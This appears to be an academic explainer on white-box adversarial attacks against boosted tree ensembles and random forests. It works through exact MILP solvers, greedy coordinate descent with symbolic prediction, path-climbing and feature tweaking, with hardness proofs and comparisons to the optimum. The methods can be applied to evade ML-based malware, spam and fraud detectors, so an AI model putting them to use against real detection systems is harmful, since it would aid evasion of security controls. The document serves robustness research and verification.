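# Heuristic and greedy white-box attacks on boosted decision tree ensembles

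## How tree ensembles predict, and what the smallest adversarial change is

A decision tree ensemble adds the outputs of many decision trees to make one prediction. The two main kinds are gradient boosted decision trees (GBDT, or simply boosted trees) and random forests. Both are used mostly on tabular data, which consists of rows of named features such as age or account balance. Their applications include spam filtering, fraud detection and malware classification, where someone gains when the model errs. An adversarial attack starts from an input that the model assigns to one class and looks for a slightly changed input, called an adversarial example, that the model assigns to another. Heuristic white-box attacks use the trees' thresholds and leaf values to find small changes quickly, but they don't prove that no smaller change exists.

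These models remain in wide use. Seventeen of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015 used XGBoost, one of the main software packages for boosted trees (Chen and Guestrin, 2016). Neural networks have since become serious rivals on tabular data but have not displaced trees. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a pretrained foundation model on 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner.

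### From leaf values to a score

A decision tree consists of internal nodes and leaves. Each internal node compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold. An input at or below the threshold goes to the left child, any other input goes to the right child, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. (Some trees test combinations of features at a node, but ensembles seldom use them.)

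An ensemble of K trees passes the input through every tree and adds the K leaf values it reaches:

f(x) = f1(x) + f2(x) + … + fK(x)

This sum is the score. With two classes, its sign is the predicted class.

Boosted trees and random forests are trained differently. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the loss that remains after the earlier ones, then scales down the new tree's leaf values by a shrinkage factor to leave room for later trees to improve the model. A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a random sample of the training data, and averages their votes. Averaging only divides the sum by a constant, so if each leaf value is the share of one class among the training points in that leaf, minus one half, the sign of the sum is again the prediction. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, therefore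 treat both kinds as one model class, and an attack on one generally runs on the other.

With more than two classes, a boosted model has one group of trees per class and predicts the class whose group has the highest sum. An attack that tries to move an input from one class to another needs only the groups for those two classes. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) reduces this case to the two-class problem by flipping the signs of the leaf values in one group and combining the two groups into a single ensemble, which has twice as many trees as one group.

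### A three-tree example

The following ensemble is small enough to work through by hand. It has two features, x1 and x2, and three trees:

- Tree 1 gives −2 if x1 is at most 4, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −1 if x2 is at most 6, and +2 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives +2 if x1 is above 7. Otherwise it gives −1 if x2 is at most 3, and +1 if x2 is above 3.

The input (2, 2) reaches leaves with values −2, −1 and −1, so its score is −4 and the model classifies it as negative. The attacker wants a nearby point with a positive score.

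The inputs that reach a node form its box. The root's box is the whole input space, and each split narrows the range of one feature. For example, the box of the −1 leaf in Tree 3 contains the inputs with x1 at most 7, from the root's test, and x2 at most 3, from the next test. An input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and the list of these leaves is its leaf tuple. The inputs that share a leaf tuple fill the intersection of the leaves' boxes, which is also a box.

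The four thresholds cut the plane into nine cells with these scores:

| | x1 ≤ 4 | 4 < x1 ≤ 7 | x1 > 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 > 6** | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| **3 < x2 ≤ 6** | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| **x2 ≤ 3** | −4 | −1 | +2 |

The two cells that score +2 form one box, so there are eight boxes in total. All inputs in those two cells reach the same leaves, because tree 3 does not test x2 when x1 is above 7 and no other tree has a threshold at 3.

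There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 leaf tuples but only eight boxes. The other four tuples are invalid, meaning that no input reaches all their leaves. Two of them require x1 to be both at most 4 and above 7, and the other two require x2 to be both at most 3 and above 6. Five of the eight valid tuples have a positive score.

Checking the boxes in pairs is enough to find such conflicts. Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a common region. On any single feature, the shared interval runs from the highest lower end to the lowest upper end, and it cannot be empty because the boxes that supply those two ends overlap. Three discs, by contrast, can overlap in pairs without having a common point. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents the same fact as a graph in which each leaf is a vertex and an edge joins two leaves whose boxes overlap.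 A set of mutually connected leaves, one from each tree, corresponds to a possible output of the ensemble.

The usual attacks on neural networks, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), fail here because they use the gradient of the model's loss to choose a direction. A tree ensemble's score is constant inside a box, so its gradient there is zero. At a border where the score jumps, the gradient does not exist. Estimating the gradient from small trial steps does not help much either. For example, starting from (2, 2), raising x2 by 1 or raising x1 by 2 leaves the score at −4. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, uses FGSM examples to harden its neural network, but for the same reason it has to use examples from a random-search attack for its random forest and XGBoost models.

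### Measuring the change

The optimal perturbation is the smallest change that flips the prediction, and r* is its size:

r* = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ and x receive different classes

What counts as smallest depends on the norm ‖·‖, which stands for the cost of a change to the attacker. Kantchelian and colleagues work with four:

- L0 is the number of features changed, however large each change is. It suits an attacker who can alter only a few features but can alter those freely.
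- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. It also favours changes to few features, but charges for their size.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, which favours small changes over more features.
- L-infinity is the largest single change. Once one feature has moved by some amount, all others can move by as much at no extra cost.

If all features are binary, L1 and squared L2 are the same as L0, and L-infinity is useless for comparing adversarial changes because they all have size 1.

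The value of r* depends on the model and the input, not on what the attacker knows, but access affects how easily an attacker can approach it. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) separates the black-box setting, where the adversary can only submit inputs and observe outputs, from the white-box setting, where the adversary has the model's full structure and parameters. A real attacker may well lack the model file, but Kantchelian and colleagues assume full access because they want to measure the model's worst-case weakness.

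### The nearest point of a box

Since the whole of a box has the same score, the only point in it that matters to the attacker is the one closest to the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, state the rule for finding it, which amounts to clipping each coordinate to the box:

- if the coordinate already lies inside the box's interval for that feature, keep it;
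- if it lies below the interval, raise it to the lower end;
- if it lies above the interval, reduce it to the upper end.

Clipping takes O(d) time for d features. The clipped point is the nearest point in the box under all four norms. This is because a box restricts each feature separately, so clipping makes the change to each feature as small as possible, and making any of these changes larger never reduces any of the norms.

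A value equal to a threshold goes left, so a box contains its upper end but not its lower end. To enter a box from below, the attacker must exceed the threshold by some amount, however small. The distance r* is then a limit that no point attains. Software handles this with a small constant, which Kantchelian and colleagues set to 0.0001.

Clipping (2, 2) to the five boxes with positive scores gives the following distances, leaving out the tiny extra step over each threshold:

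| Box | Score | Nearest point, just past | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 < x1 ≤ 7, 3 < x2 ≤ 6 | +1 | (4, 3) | 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 > 6 | +1 | (2, 6) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 6 | +2 | (7, 2) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 > 6 | +4 | (4, 6) | 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 4 |
| x1 > 7, x2 > 6 | +5 | (7, 6) | 2 | 9 | 6.40 | 5 |

Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, the best adversarial example lies just past (4, 3), and r* is 3, 2.24 and 2 respectively. Neither change is enough by itself, since moving only x1 past 4 brings the score to −1 and moving only x2 past 3 brings it to −2. Under L0 this point is not optimal, because the attacker can succeed by changing one feature, raising either x2 past 6 or x1 past 7, so r* is 1.

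Listing every box and clipping to each one is exact. For a single tree it is also fast, since there is only one box per leaf, and Chen and colleagues give a version that runs in time proportional to the size of the tree.

### Why the optimum is hard to find

An ensemble of K trees with N leaves each has up to N^K leaf tuples, so the list of boxes can become very long. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, attacked a handwritten-digit model in which 400 trees of depth 8 decide between any two classes. A tree of that depth has up to 256 leaves, so there are up to 256^400 leaf tuples, a number with 964 digits. Many of these tuples are invalid because their boxes conflict, but enumerating the rest can still take exponential time. Chen and colleagues show that the work is also bounded by O((2KN)^d), which is polynomial for a fixed number of features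 d. This bound helps with two or three features, but the digit images have 784.

A cleverer enumeration is unlikely to solve the problem in general. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding an input with a positive score, at any distance, is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but a method that finds answers in polynomial time for every ensemble would do the same for a large class of problems for which no such method is known. Their proof converts one of these problems, 3-SAT, into ensembles. A 3-SAT formula consists of m clauses. Each clause lists three conditions of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false", and holds if at least one of them is met. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes all m clauses hold. In the conversion, each variable becomes a feature that counts as true above 0.5, and each clause becomes a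 tree that tests its three variables in turn. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false, and its leaf gets the value −m, while all other leaves get +1. An assignment that satisfies every clause therefore scores m, and one that fails any clause scores at most −m + (m − 1) = −1, so a positive score is possible exactly when the formula has a solution.

This is a worst-case result about purpose-built ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ordinarily trained models may be easy to attack in practice. An attacker can also usually obtain an input from the other class, so finding some input with the desired score is rarely the hard part.

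Wang and colleagues show that finding the nearest adversarial example can be hard even when finding any adversarial example is trivial. They study ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test. The score of such an ensemble is a sum of one term per feature, so the attacker can reach the highest possible score by choosing the best value of each feature separately. Yet deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L1 or L2 distance is NP-complete. Crossing a threshold adds distance and raises the score, and the attacker has to raise the score enough without exceeding the distance limit, which is the knapsack problem. Under L-infinity, each feature can change by the full allowed distance regardless of the others. Under L0, every changed feature adds the same distance, so the attacker can take the features with the largest gains. For stumps, both of these norms have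 polynomial-time algorithms. For ensembles of deeper trees, the problem is NP-complete under every norm.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that checking robustness remains NP-hard under L0, L1 and L2 even for "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees must keep their thresholds on the same feature far apart. A similar problem is computing counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what small change to their data would have altered a decision. The survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that single decision trees are among the few models for which this is tractable, and that it is hard for ensembles. Most of the results in the survey assume binary features.

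### Exact solvers, attacks and verifiers

An exact solver still finds r*, but its running time may be exponential. The usual choice is the mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) of Kantchelian and colleagues, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It uses all thresholds and leaf values, the input and the norm. Each distinct threshold test becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, and each leaf gets a variable that equals 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf. The example ensemble needs four test variables and seven leaf variables, and the programme grows only linearly with the model. The constraints keep the tests consistent with each other (an x1 of at most 4 is also at most 7), select exactly one leaf per tree in agreement with the tests, and force the sum of the selected leaf values across zero. The test variables determine the interval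 in which each feature lies, and therefore the distance, which the solver minimises. If it runs to completion, its answer is optimal up to numerical tolerance.

An attack lacks this guarantee. Any adversarial example it finds does flip the prediction, so the size of the change is an upper bound on r*. An attack on the example ensemble that stops just past (2, 6) gives an upper bound of 4 on r* under L1. The true value is 3, so the attack's ratio to the optimum is 4/3, or about 1.33. If an attack finds nothing within some distance, an adversarial example may still exist there, as Wang and colleagues point out.

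A verifier returns a lower bound on the smallest adversarial change, a distance within which it can prove that no adversarial example exists. The simplest one that Chen and colleagues describe takes the highest leaf value in each tree whose box comes within a given distance of the input, and adds these values up. If the total is negative, no point within that distance can have a positive score. In the example, with distances in L1, the total at distance 2 is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2, so the input is safe up to that distance. Just beyond 2, the +1 leaf of Tree 1 comes into range, the total becomes +1 − 1 + 1 = +1, and the proof fails. The bound is therefore 2, which is 1 less than the true value, because the calculation assumes that an attacker can reach the +1 leaves of both Tree 1 and Tree 3 by moving only the larger of the two distances. This assumption holds under L-infinity, so the bound of 2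 is exact there. Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging trees into groups and checking which leaves overlap, which takes more computation as the groups get larger.

For this input, the verifier and the attack together show that r* under L1 is between 2 and 4. When a model is too large for an exact solver, they can give only an interval like this, and a better attack lowers its upper bound.

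## Changing one feature at a time with symbolic prediction

The MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues finds the optimal perturbation, but the solver can run for hours on a difficult model. Their 2016 paper therefore also gives a fast attack that changes one feature at a time until the prediction flips. Kantchelian's doctoral thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, calls the two methods the first exact and approximate automatic evasion algorithms for tree ensembles. The 2016 paper does mention one earlier attack on such models, a genetic algorithm for malicious PDF files, but it has settings to tune and the fast attack has none. Speed mattered because the group wanted more than 11 million adversarial examples for a training method called adversarial boosting.

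### The greedy loop

The attack is a form of coordinate descent, an optimisation method that adjusts one variable at a time and holds the others still. For an input x with a negative score, it works as follows:

1. Start with x′ = x.
2. Among all inputs that differ from x′ in exactly one feature, move to the one with the highest score.
3. Stop if the prediction has flipped. Otherwise, return to step 2.

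For an input with a positive score, the attack lowers the score instead.

This rule is greedy because it takes the largest immediate gain without considering later steps. It also ignores how far each feature moves, which suits the L0 norm, the only one Kantchelian and colleagues target with it. The number of changed features is at most the number of steps, and it can be lower because a later step may change the same feature again, which doesn't increase the L0 distance.

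The loop doesn't depend on trees. Kantchelian and colleagues ran a similar one on a neural network and a support vector machine, where they had to try a grid of values by brute force at every step. Trees don't need a grid because, if the other features stay fixed, all values between two neighbouring thresholds give the same score, so one value from each interval is enough. From (2, 2) in the example ensemble, x1 and x2 each have two other intervals, which makes four candidates.

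A large ensemble has thousands of candidates, and passing each one through every tree would be slow. Symbolic prediction computes all their scores in a single pass down each tree.

### One pass down each tree

Symbolic prediction follows every path that an input x could take through a tree if at most one feature were changed, without fixing which feature or what value. Ordinary prediction follows only the path of a fully specified input. Symbolic prediction resembles symbolic execution in software testing, which runs a program on unknown inputs and collects the conditions that lead to each branch.

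On the way down, the pass keeps an interval of allowed values for each feature the path has tested. Every node narrows one of these intervals, differently for the left and right children. Once an interval no longer contains x's value for a feature, that feature must change. The pass drops a branch if an interval becomes empty or if two features would have to change. When it reaches a leaf that requires one change, it records the feature, the interval of values that lead there, and the leaf value.

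Tree 3 of the example shows when the pass ignores a branch. Suppose the input is (8, 2), which reaches the +2 leaf because x1 is above 7. The input goes left at the root only if x1 changes to at most 7. The −1 leaf below also requires x2 to be at most 3, which already holds, so the pass records "x1, at most 7, −1". The +1 leaf requires x2 to be above 3, which would be a second change, so the pass ignores it.

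From the usual starting input (2, 2), every other leaf is within reach of a single change:

| Tree | Feature | Interval | Leaf value | Current leaf value | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | above 4 | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2 | x2 | above 6 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| 3 | x1 | above 7 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| 3 | x2 | above 3 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The last column is the leaf value minus the value of the leaf that the input reaches now, so each entry is how much the tree would shift the total score. A tree that a change does not affect has no entry for that change and counts as zero, so the attack can add up the variations without checking that tree again.

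The attack then combines the entries across trees. For each feature, it sorts the ends of the recorded intervals and sweeps from low to high with a running total, adding an entry's variation when it enters the interval and subtracting it when it leaves. For x1, the total is 0 up to 4, then +3 up to 7, and +6 beyond, because a value above 7 lies in both intervals. For x2, the total is 0 up to 3, then +2 up to 6, and +5 beyond.

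The highest total is +6, so the attack moves x1 just past 7. The score rises from −4 to +2, and the attack stops after one step.

### Optimal in one norm, far off in others

Changing one feature is optimal under L0. It does poorly in the other norms because it moves x1 by 5, which is 1.67 times the optimal distance under L1, 2.24 times under L2 and 2.5 times under L-infinity.

Part of the excess arises because the attack ignores distance when it chooses a change. Moving x2 past 6 would also flip the prediction, at a distance of only 4, but it raises the score by 5 rather than 6. The rest arises because the attack stops after changing one feature, while the optimum under these norms, just past (4, 3), changes two features.

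The rule can be adapted to L1 by dividing each gain by the distance it requires, but this is the usual shortcut for the knapsack problem, and it can miss the smallest change even on stumps. It does work on the example. Moving x2 past 3 gains 2 for a distance of 1, which is the highest ratio available, and moving x1 past 4 is then the best next step. The two changes bring the score to +1 at the optimal distance of 3. For a case where the rule fails, suppose the score is −9, one feature gains 3 at a distance of 1, and another gains 10 at a distance of 4. The rule changes the first feature because its ratio is higher, then has to change the second as well, and ends at a distance of 5. Changing only the second would have been enough, at a distance of 4.

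### How much work symbolic prediction saves

Let |T| be the number of trees and |f| the size of the model, in total internal nodes. A balanced tree has a depth of about log(|f|/|T|), where logarithms are base 2.

Brute force has at most |f| candidates to score, because each threshold adds at most one new interval. Scoring a candidate means passing it through all |T| trees, at log(|f|/|T|) comparisons per tree. The cost of one attack step is therefore proportional to

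|f| · |T| · log(|f|/|T|)

Symbolic prediction visits each node at most once. Where a path divides, it copies the intervals collected so far, and there are no more of these than levels in the tree. All the passes together thus cost about |f| log(|f|/|T|). They produce at most one entry per leaf, and sorting the entries takes a time proportional to |f| log |f|. The sorting dominates, so the cost of a step is proportional to

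|f| · log |f|

Kantchelian and colleagues attacked a boosted model with 1,000 trees of maximum depth 4. Each tree has up to 15 internal nodes, so |f| is up to 15,000. Brute force therefore takes 15,000 × 1,000 × log₂ 15, or about 59 million operations per step. Symbolic prediction takes 15,000 × log₂ 15,000, or about 208,000, which is roughly 280 times fewer.

The paper's phrase "exponential improvement" overstates the gain, because brute force already runs in polynomial time. The gain is |T| log(|f|/|T|) / log |f|, which grows a little more slowly than the number of trees. With 10,000 trees of the same size, it would be about 2,270.

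The real gain also depends on how many trees brute force rescores. The formula assumes that brute force rescores every tree for every candidate, but changing one pixel affects only the trees that test it. If the 15,000 thresholds were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, each pixel would appear in at most about 19 trees. Rescoring only those trees would take around 1.1 million operations, about five times as many as symbolic prediction. Trees usually concentrate on the most informative pixels, which makes the difference larger.

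On the other hand, symbolic prediction rarely visits the whole tree. In a full tree of depth 4 where no path tests the same feature twice, changing one feature can lead to a leaf only if x fails at most one of the four tests on the path to it. Five of the 16 leaves meet this condition, and the pass enters 10 of the 15 internal nodes. At depth 8, it would reach 9 of 256 leaves and enter 36 of 255 internal nodes. The bound of one visit per node therefore becomes very loose for deep trees.

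An earlier version of the paper used a simpler procedure with a fixed step size α. It followed the path of x down each tree and checked at each node whether adding α to the tested feature would send the input to the other branch. If so, it compared the leaf the input would then reach with the current one and attributed the difference to that feature. One walk per tree thus gave the effect of adding α to each feature, one feature at a time.

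The result depends heavily on the step size α. From (2, 2) in the example, a step of 1 has no effect. A step of 3 gives gains of 3 for x1 and 2 for x2, but neither change flips the prediction. A step of 6 gives gains of 6 and 5, and either change flips it. Symbolic prediction covers all step sizes at once. With binary features, the two methods don't differ, because each feature has only one other value.

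### When the best first change is a mistake

The loop can go wrong when a tree's output helps the attack only if several features change together. For example, an ensemble might have two trees and three binary features, a, b and c, all 0 at the start. Tree A gives −1 if a is 1, and −3 otherwise. Tree B gives +4 if b and c are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Features flipped | Tree A | Tree B | Score |
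|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| a | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| b or c alone | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| a and one of b, c | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| b and c | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| a, b and c | −1 | +4 | +3 |

Flipping b and c is enough, so r* is 2 under L0. At the start, flipping b or c alone gains nothing and flipping a gains 2, so the attack flips a. This brings it to −1, and it still needs to flip both b and c. It finishes with three flips, 1.5 times r*.

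The ratio has no upper limit in general. Suppose m stumps on different features replace Tree A, each adding 1 to the score when its feature flips, and the other leaf values make the initial score −m + 0.5. Suppose also that Tree B adds 2m when both b and c flip. Flipping these two features is enough to change the prediction, but the attack flips the stumps' features one at a time because each flip raises the score immediately. It therefore needs m flips instead of two, a ratio of m/2, which is 5 for ten stumps.

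An attack that tried all pairs of features at each step would solve both examples. For the digit images, it would have to search 306,936 pairs instead of 784 single pixels, and it would still fail on a tree where progress requires changing three features together.

These failures occur only when trees combine features. For stumps, the exact L0 method of Wang and colleagues takes the features with the largest gains first, in O(T + d log d) time for T stumps and d features. The greedy loop chooses features in the same order, so it is also optimal on stumps.

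The attack is also optimal on any tree ensemble when changing one feature is enough to flip the prediction, because its first step finds the highest score that a single change can reach. If the prediction does not flip after that step, r* is at least 2 under L0, so the first step also verifies exactly whether the prediction is robust to every single-feature change.

For some models, changing a single feature is very often enough to cause an error. Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 stumps and counted the test inputs that the model either already gets wrong or gets wrong after one feature changes. The share was 100% on a diabetes dataset and 95.62% on a breast cancer dataset, even though the models were trained to be robust under L-infinity. It was lower for image models, at 26.43% for telling handwritten 2s from 6s and 4.50% for telling 1s from 5s.

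Single small trees can be just as fragile. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies large sets of sparse decision trees that predict about equally well. Its experiments on three datasets, including credit records and the COMPAS criminal justice data, allowed one binary feature to be flipped per input. The flip had no effect on one tree but reduced every other tree's accuracy by at least 60%, so a greedy attack has little opportunity to make a mistake on models like these.

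Evading larger models often takes several changes, so an early mistake matters. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) used the MILP to minimise the L0 distance for 3,416 malicious PDF files against four monotonic boosted models, in which adding a feature to a file never makes it look more harmless. Deleting two features was enough for 10% of the files. Six changes were enough for every file against the model with ten trees, and the maximum across all four models was 15. The greedy error can still occur in monotonic models, as in the three-feature example above, where no flip ever lowers the score.

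The PDF experiment also shows a limit of searching in feature space, whether greedily or exactly. When the researchers turned the changed feature vectors back into real files, none was still malicious because the attack had deleted the exploit.

### Plateaus and cycles

After flipping a in the three-feature example, the attack is on a plateau where no single change raises the score. Flipping either b or c leaves it at −1. The loop requires a move, so it picks one of these two. If it flips b, flipping c then raises the score by 4, and the attack succeeds.

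If the plateau is wider, the attack may never leave it. For example, we can add a fourth binary feature, d, and have Tree B give +4 only if b, c and d are all 1. The attack again flips a first, and then b, c and d tie at no gain. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it flips b. On the next step, flipping any of the three still leaves the score at −1, so the attack flips b back and repeats these two moves forever.

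The algorithm as published by Kantchelian and colleagues has no rule against this. Breaking ties at random would eventually lead the attack off the plateau in this example. It does not help where every available change lowers the score, because the attack can step down and then straight back up without meeting a tie. For binary features, a simple remedy is to forbid the attack from flipping a feature back. The attack then stops after at most one step per feature, whether or not it has found an adversarial example.

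No rule of this kind can guarantee success in general. In their hardness proof, Kantchelian and colleagues encode 3-SAT formulas as ensembles whose score falls with each unsatisfied clause. On these ensembles, each step of the attack flips the variable that leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied, so the attack is a local search for a satisfying assignment. A version that always found one in polynomial time would solve an NP-complete problem.

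Large trained ensembles are probably less prone to plateaus. Boosting with a small learning rate spreads the score over many trees with different leaf values, so changing some pixel will usually produce a gain, and exact ties between gains should be rare. Endless loops are therefore unlikely, but the attack can still choose the wrong feature first.

### The missing comparison with the optimum

Kantchelian and colleagues don't report how close their fast greedy attack comes to the L0 optimum, saying only that it finds examples of good quality. They could have measured this for their boosted model by running the attack on the same 100 test digits for which they had computed the exact optimum.

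According to the earlier version of the paper, the fast attack finds an adversarial example in less than a second, while the exact method can take several hours on models repeatedly retrained on such examples. The same version reports that changing as few as 8 pixels could fool the original model. A greedy attack therefore needs about eight correct choices in a row to match the optimum in that case, unless it can make up for a poor choice.

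On a hardened model, the MILP solver had not finished after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues gave it the fast attack's answer as a starting solution and took the best result after an hour. The paper does not report the difference between the two answers, which would have put a lower limit on the fast attack's error.

In later papers, "Kantchelian's attack" usually means the MILP, so a reader looking for this comparison could easily mistake MILP results for results on the greedy attack. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses the name for the exact method under L-infinity. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) evaluates its models with the MILP, which it describes as the strongest white-box attack. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) labels the MILP "kantchelian".

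The choice of norm is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues' 2020 review of the field found that earlier work on verifying tree ensembles had considered only L-infinity. An attack that counts changed features but ignores how much each one changes cannot do well on that measure, as its ratio of 2.5 on the example ensemble illustrates.

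## Following tree paths and flipping binary features

Symbolic prediction finds the best change to a single feature. But reaching a leaf often depends on several features, so an attack can also choose a leaf and make all the necessary changes at once.

### Climbing to a nearby leaf

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attack a single decision tree in this way. To the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first attack on such models. It works as follows:

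1. Find the leaf that the input reaches.
2. Go up to its parent and look under the parent's other child for a leaf with a different class.
3. If there is none, go up another level and look again.
4. Once such a leaf turns up, change the features tested on the path between the two leaves so that the input ends at the new one.

In the published pseudocode, the loop checks the class of the changed input, but the input doesn't change until the loop has ended. A working version has to check the class of the new leaf instead.

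The attack usually changes few features. It must change the result of the test at the node where the two paths split, and below that node it changes only the features whose tests the input fails. If the leaf's sibling is a leaf with a different class, changing one feature is enough, which is optimal under L0.

Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does not explicitly minimise the size of the change. They report an average L1 size of 1.05% on handwritten digits, against 11.5% for their attacks on a neural network, a logistic regression and a support vector machine. Judging how close the tree attack is to optimal would require comparing its changes with the smallest change that would fool the same tree. The 11.5% figure cannot replace that comparison, because it comes from different models and from step sizes that the researchers chose.

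A leaf that is close in the tree can require a large change to the input. In Tree 3 of the example ensemble, taken by itself, the input (6.9, 1) reaches the −1 leaf. The attack goes up one level, finds the sibling leaf with value +1, and raises x2 from 1 to just past 3, a change of 2. Raising x1 just past 7 would reach the +2 leaf with a change of 0.1, but the attack stops before the root, where the tree tests x1. The attack's change is 20 times the smallest possible one under L1, L2 and L-infinity. For the input (6.99, 1) it is 200 times the smallest, and the ratio grows without limit as x1 approaches 7.

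The order of the tests reflects how well each split separated the training data. An input can lie close to any of the thresholds, but the climb considers the root's threshold last.

Yang and colleagues measured the resulting loss on nine two-class datasets. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1, drew 100 correctly classified inputs per dataset, and averaged the L-infinity size of the changes. They also ran a black-box attack and an exact attack.

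| Dataset | Papernot and colleagues | Black-box attack | Exact | Papernot and colleagues ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.070 | 2.00 |
| cancer | 0.459 | 0.334 | 0.255 | 1.80 |
| covtype | 0.254 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 4.98 |
| diabetes | 0.237 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 2.79 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 vs 6 | 0.189 | 0.134 | 0.079 | 2.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 vs 5 | 0.262 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 2.28 |
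| fourclass | 0.288 | 0.197 | 0.137 | 2.10 |
| halfmoon | 0.098 | 0.148 | 0.085 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, 1 vs 7 | 0.219 | 0.171 | 0.123 | 1.78 |

The climbing attack typically makes changes about twice as large as necessary. It also does worse than the black-box attack on eight of the nine datasets, though by only 0.001 on one of them. Reading the tree therefore helps little if the attack ignores distance.

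L-infinity is a harsh measure for this attack because the attack tends to change few features and may change them a lot. Even so, there is little reason to use the attack on a single tree, since clipping the input to each leaf's box is exact and fast.

### Feature tweaking

Moving an input to a leaf of the other class changes a single tree's prediction, but in an ensemble the remaining trees can outvote that tree. In *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017) therefore test each edited input on the whole ensemble.

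The researchers built the method to explain the predictions of a random forest at Yahoo that classified advertisements as low or high quality. They wanted to tell advertisers what to change in an ad rated as low quality. Such advice is a counterfactual explanation, and finding it is mathematically the same problem as the attacker's. The user supplies the cost function, for example the number of changed features or the Euclidean distance.

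For an input that the forest classifies as negative, feature tweaking works as follows:

1. Skip the trees that already vote positive.
2. In every other tree, list the paths that end at a positive leaf.
3. For each path, edit the original input so that it meets all the path's conditions, passing each threshold by a small tolerance ε.
4. Run the edited input through the whole ensemble and discard it if the prediction is still negative.
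5. Return the cheapest edited input that remains.

From (2, 2) in the example ensemble, all three trees give negative values, and they have four positive leaves between them:

| Tree | Path | Edited input, just past | Score | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 above 4 | (4, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | x2 above 6 | (2, 6) | +1 | 4 |
| 3 | x1 above 7 | (7, 2) | +2 | 5 |
| 3 | x1 at most 7, x2 above 3 | (2, 3) | −2 | 1 |

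Two edits flip the prediction, and the smaller one ends just past (2, 6). Its L1 distance is 4, compared with 5 for the coordinate descent attack, because feature tweaking compares the L1 distances of all its successful edits. The result is the same if each tree contributes +1 or −1 instead of its leaf value.

The optimum, just past (4, 3), has an L1 distance of 3. It needs both the +1 leaf of Tree 1, which requires changing x1, and the +1 leaf of Tree 3, which requires changing x2. No single path requires both changes, so the method never tries them together. The point just past (2, 6) also reaches new leaves in two trees, but only because the change that Tree 2 requires also moves x2 past Tree 3's threshold. Feature tweaking's ratio is therefore 1.33 under L1, 1.79 under L2 and 2 under L-infinity.

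### How to edit the input for a path

The formula that Tolomei and colleagues give for step 3 moves every feature on the path to its threshold, plus or minus ε, even if the input already meets that condition. For the last path in the table, it would move x1 from 2 to just below 7 as well as raising x2 past 3, which makes the L1 distance 6 instead of 1. The extra change to x1 does flip the prediction, because it takes x1 past 4, but the result is farther from the input than the point just past (2, 6).

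The formula also assumes that a path tests each feature at most once. If a path requires x1 to be above 4 and at most 7, the formula gives two different values for x1.

Clipping the input to the leaf's box solves both problems, and later work describes the method in this form. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) lists the leaves with the desired class, computes the smallest change that reaches each leaf's region, and keeps the smallest one that flips the ensemble's prediction. The paper uses feature tweaking because it is fast and can handle additional constraints, such as requiring the changed input to be plausible.

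With clipping, feature tweaking is exact for a single tree. On Tree 3 with the input (6.9, 1), it compares both positive leaves and moves x1 just past 7.

The tolerance ε matters more for explanations than for attacks, because a person following an explanation's advice may want some margin past each threshold, while an attacker wants as little as possible. Tolomei and colleagues standardise the features so that one value of ε suits all of them. An ε of 0.1 then means passing each threshold by a tenth of a standard deviation.

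### Where one path is not enough

Feature tweaking makes a single round of edits, always starting from the original input. It can therefore fail to find any adversarial example even when one is easy to reach.

Suppose five stumps test five different features and all vote negative. Three of them have to change their votes to flip the prediction, but each candidate edit changes only one, so the method discards every candidate. As published, the algorithm then returns the original input, so the user has to check whether the prediction has changed. Coordinate descent succeeds on this ensemble in three steps, which is optimal under L0.

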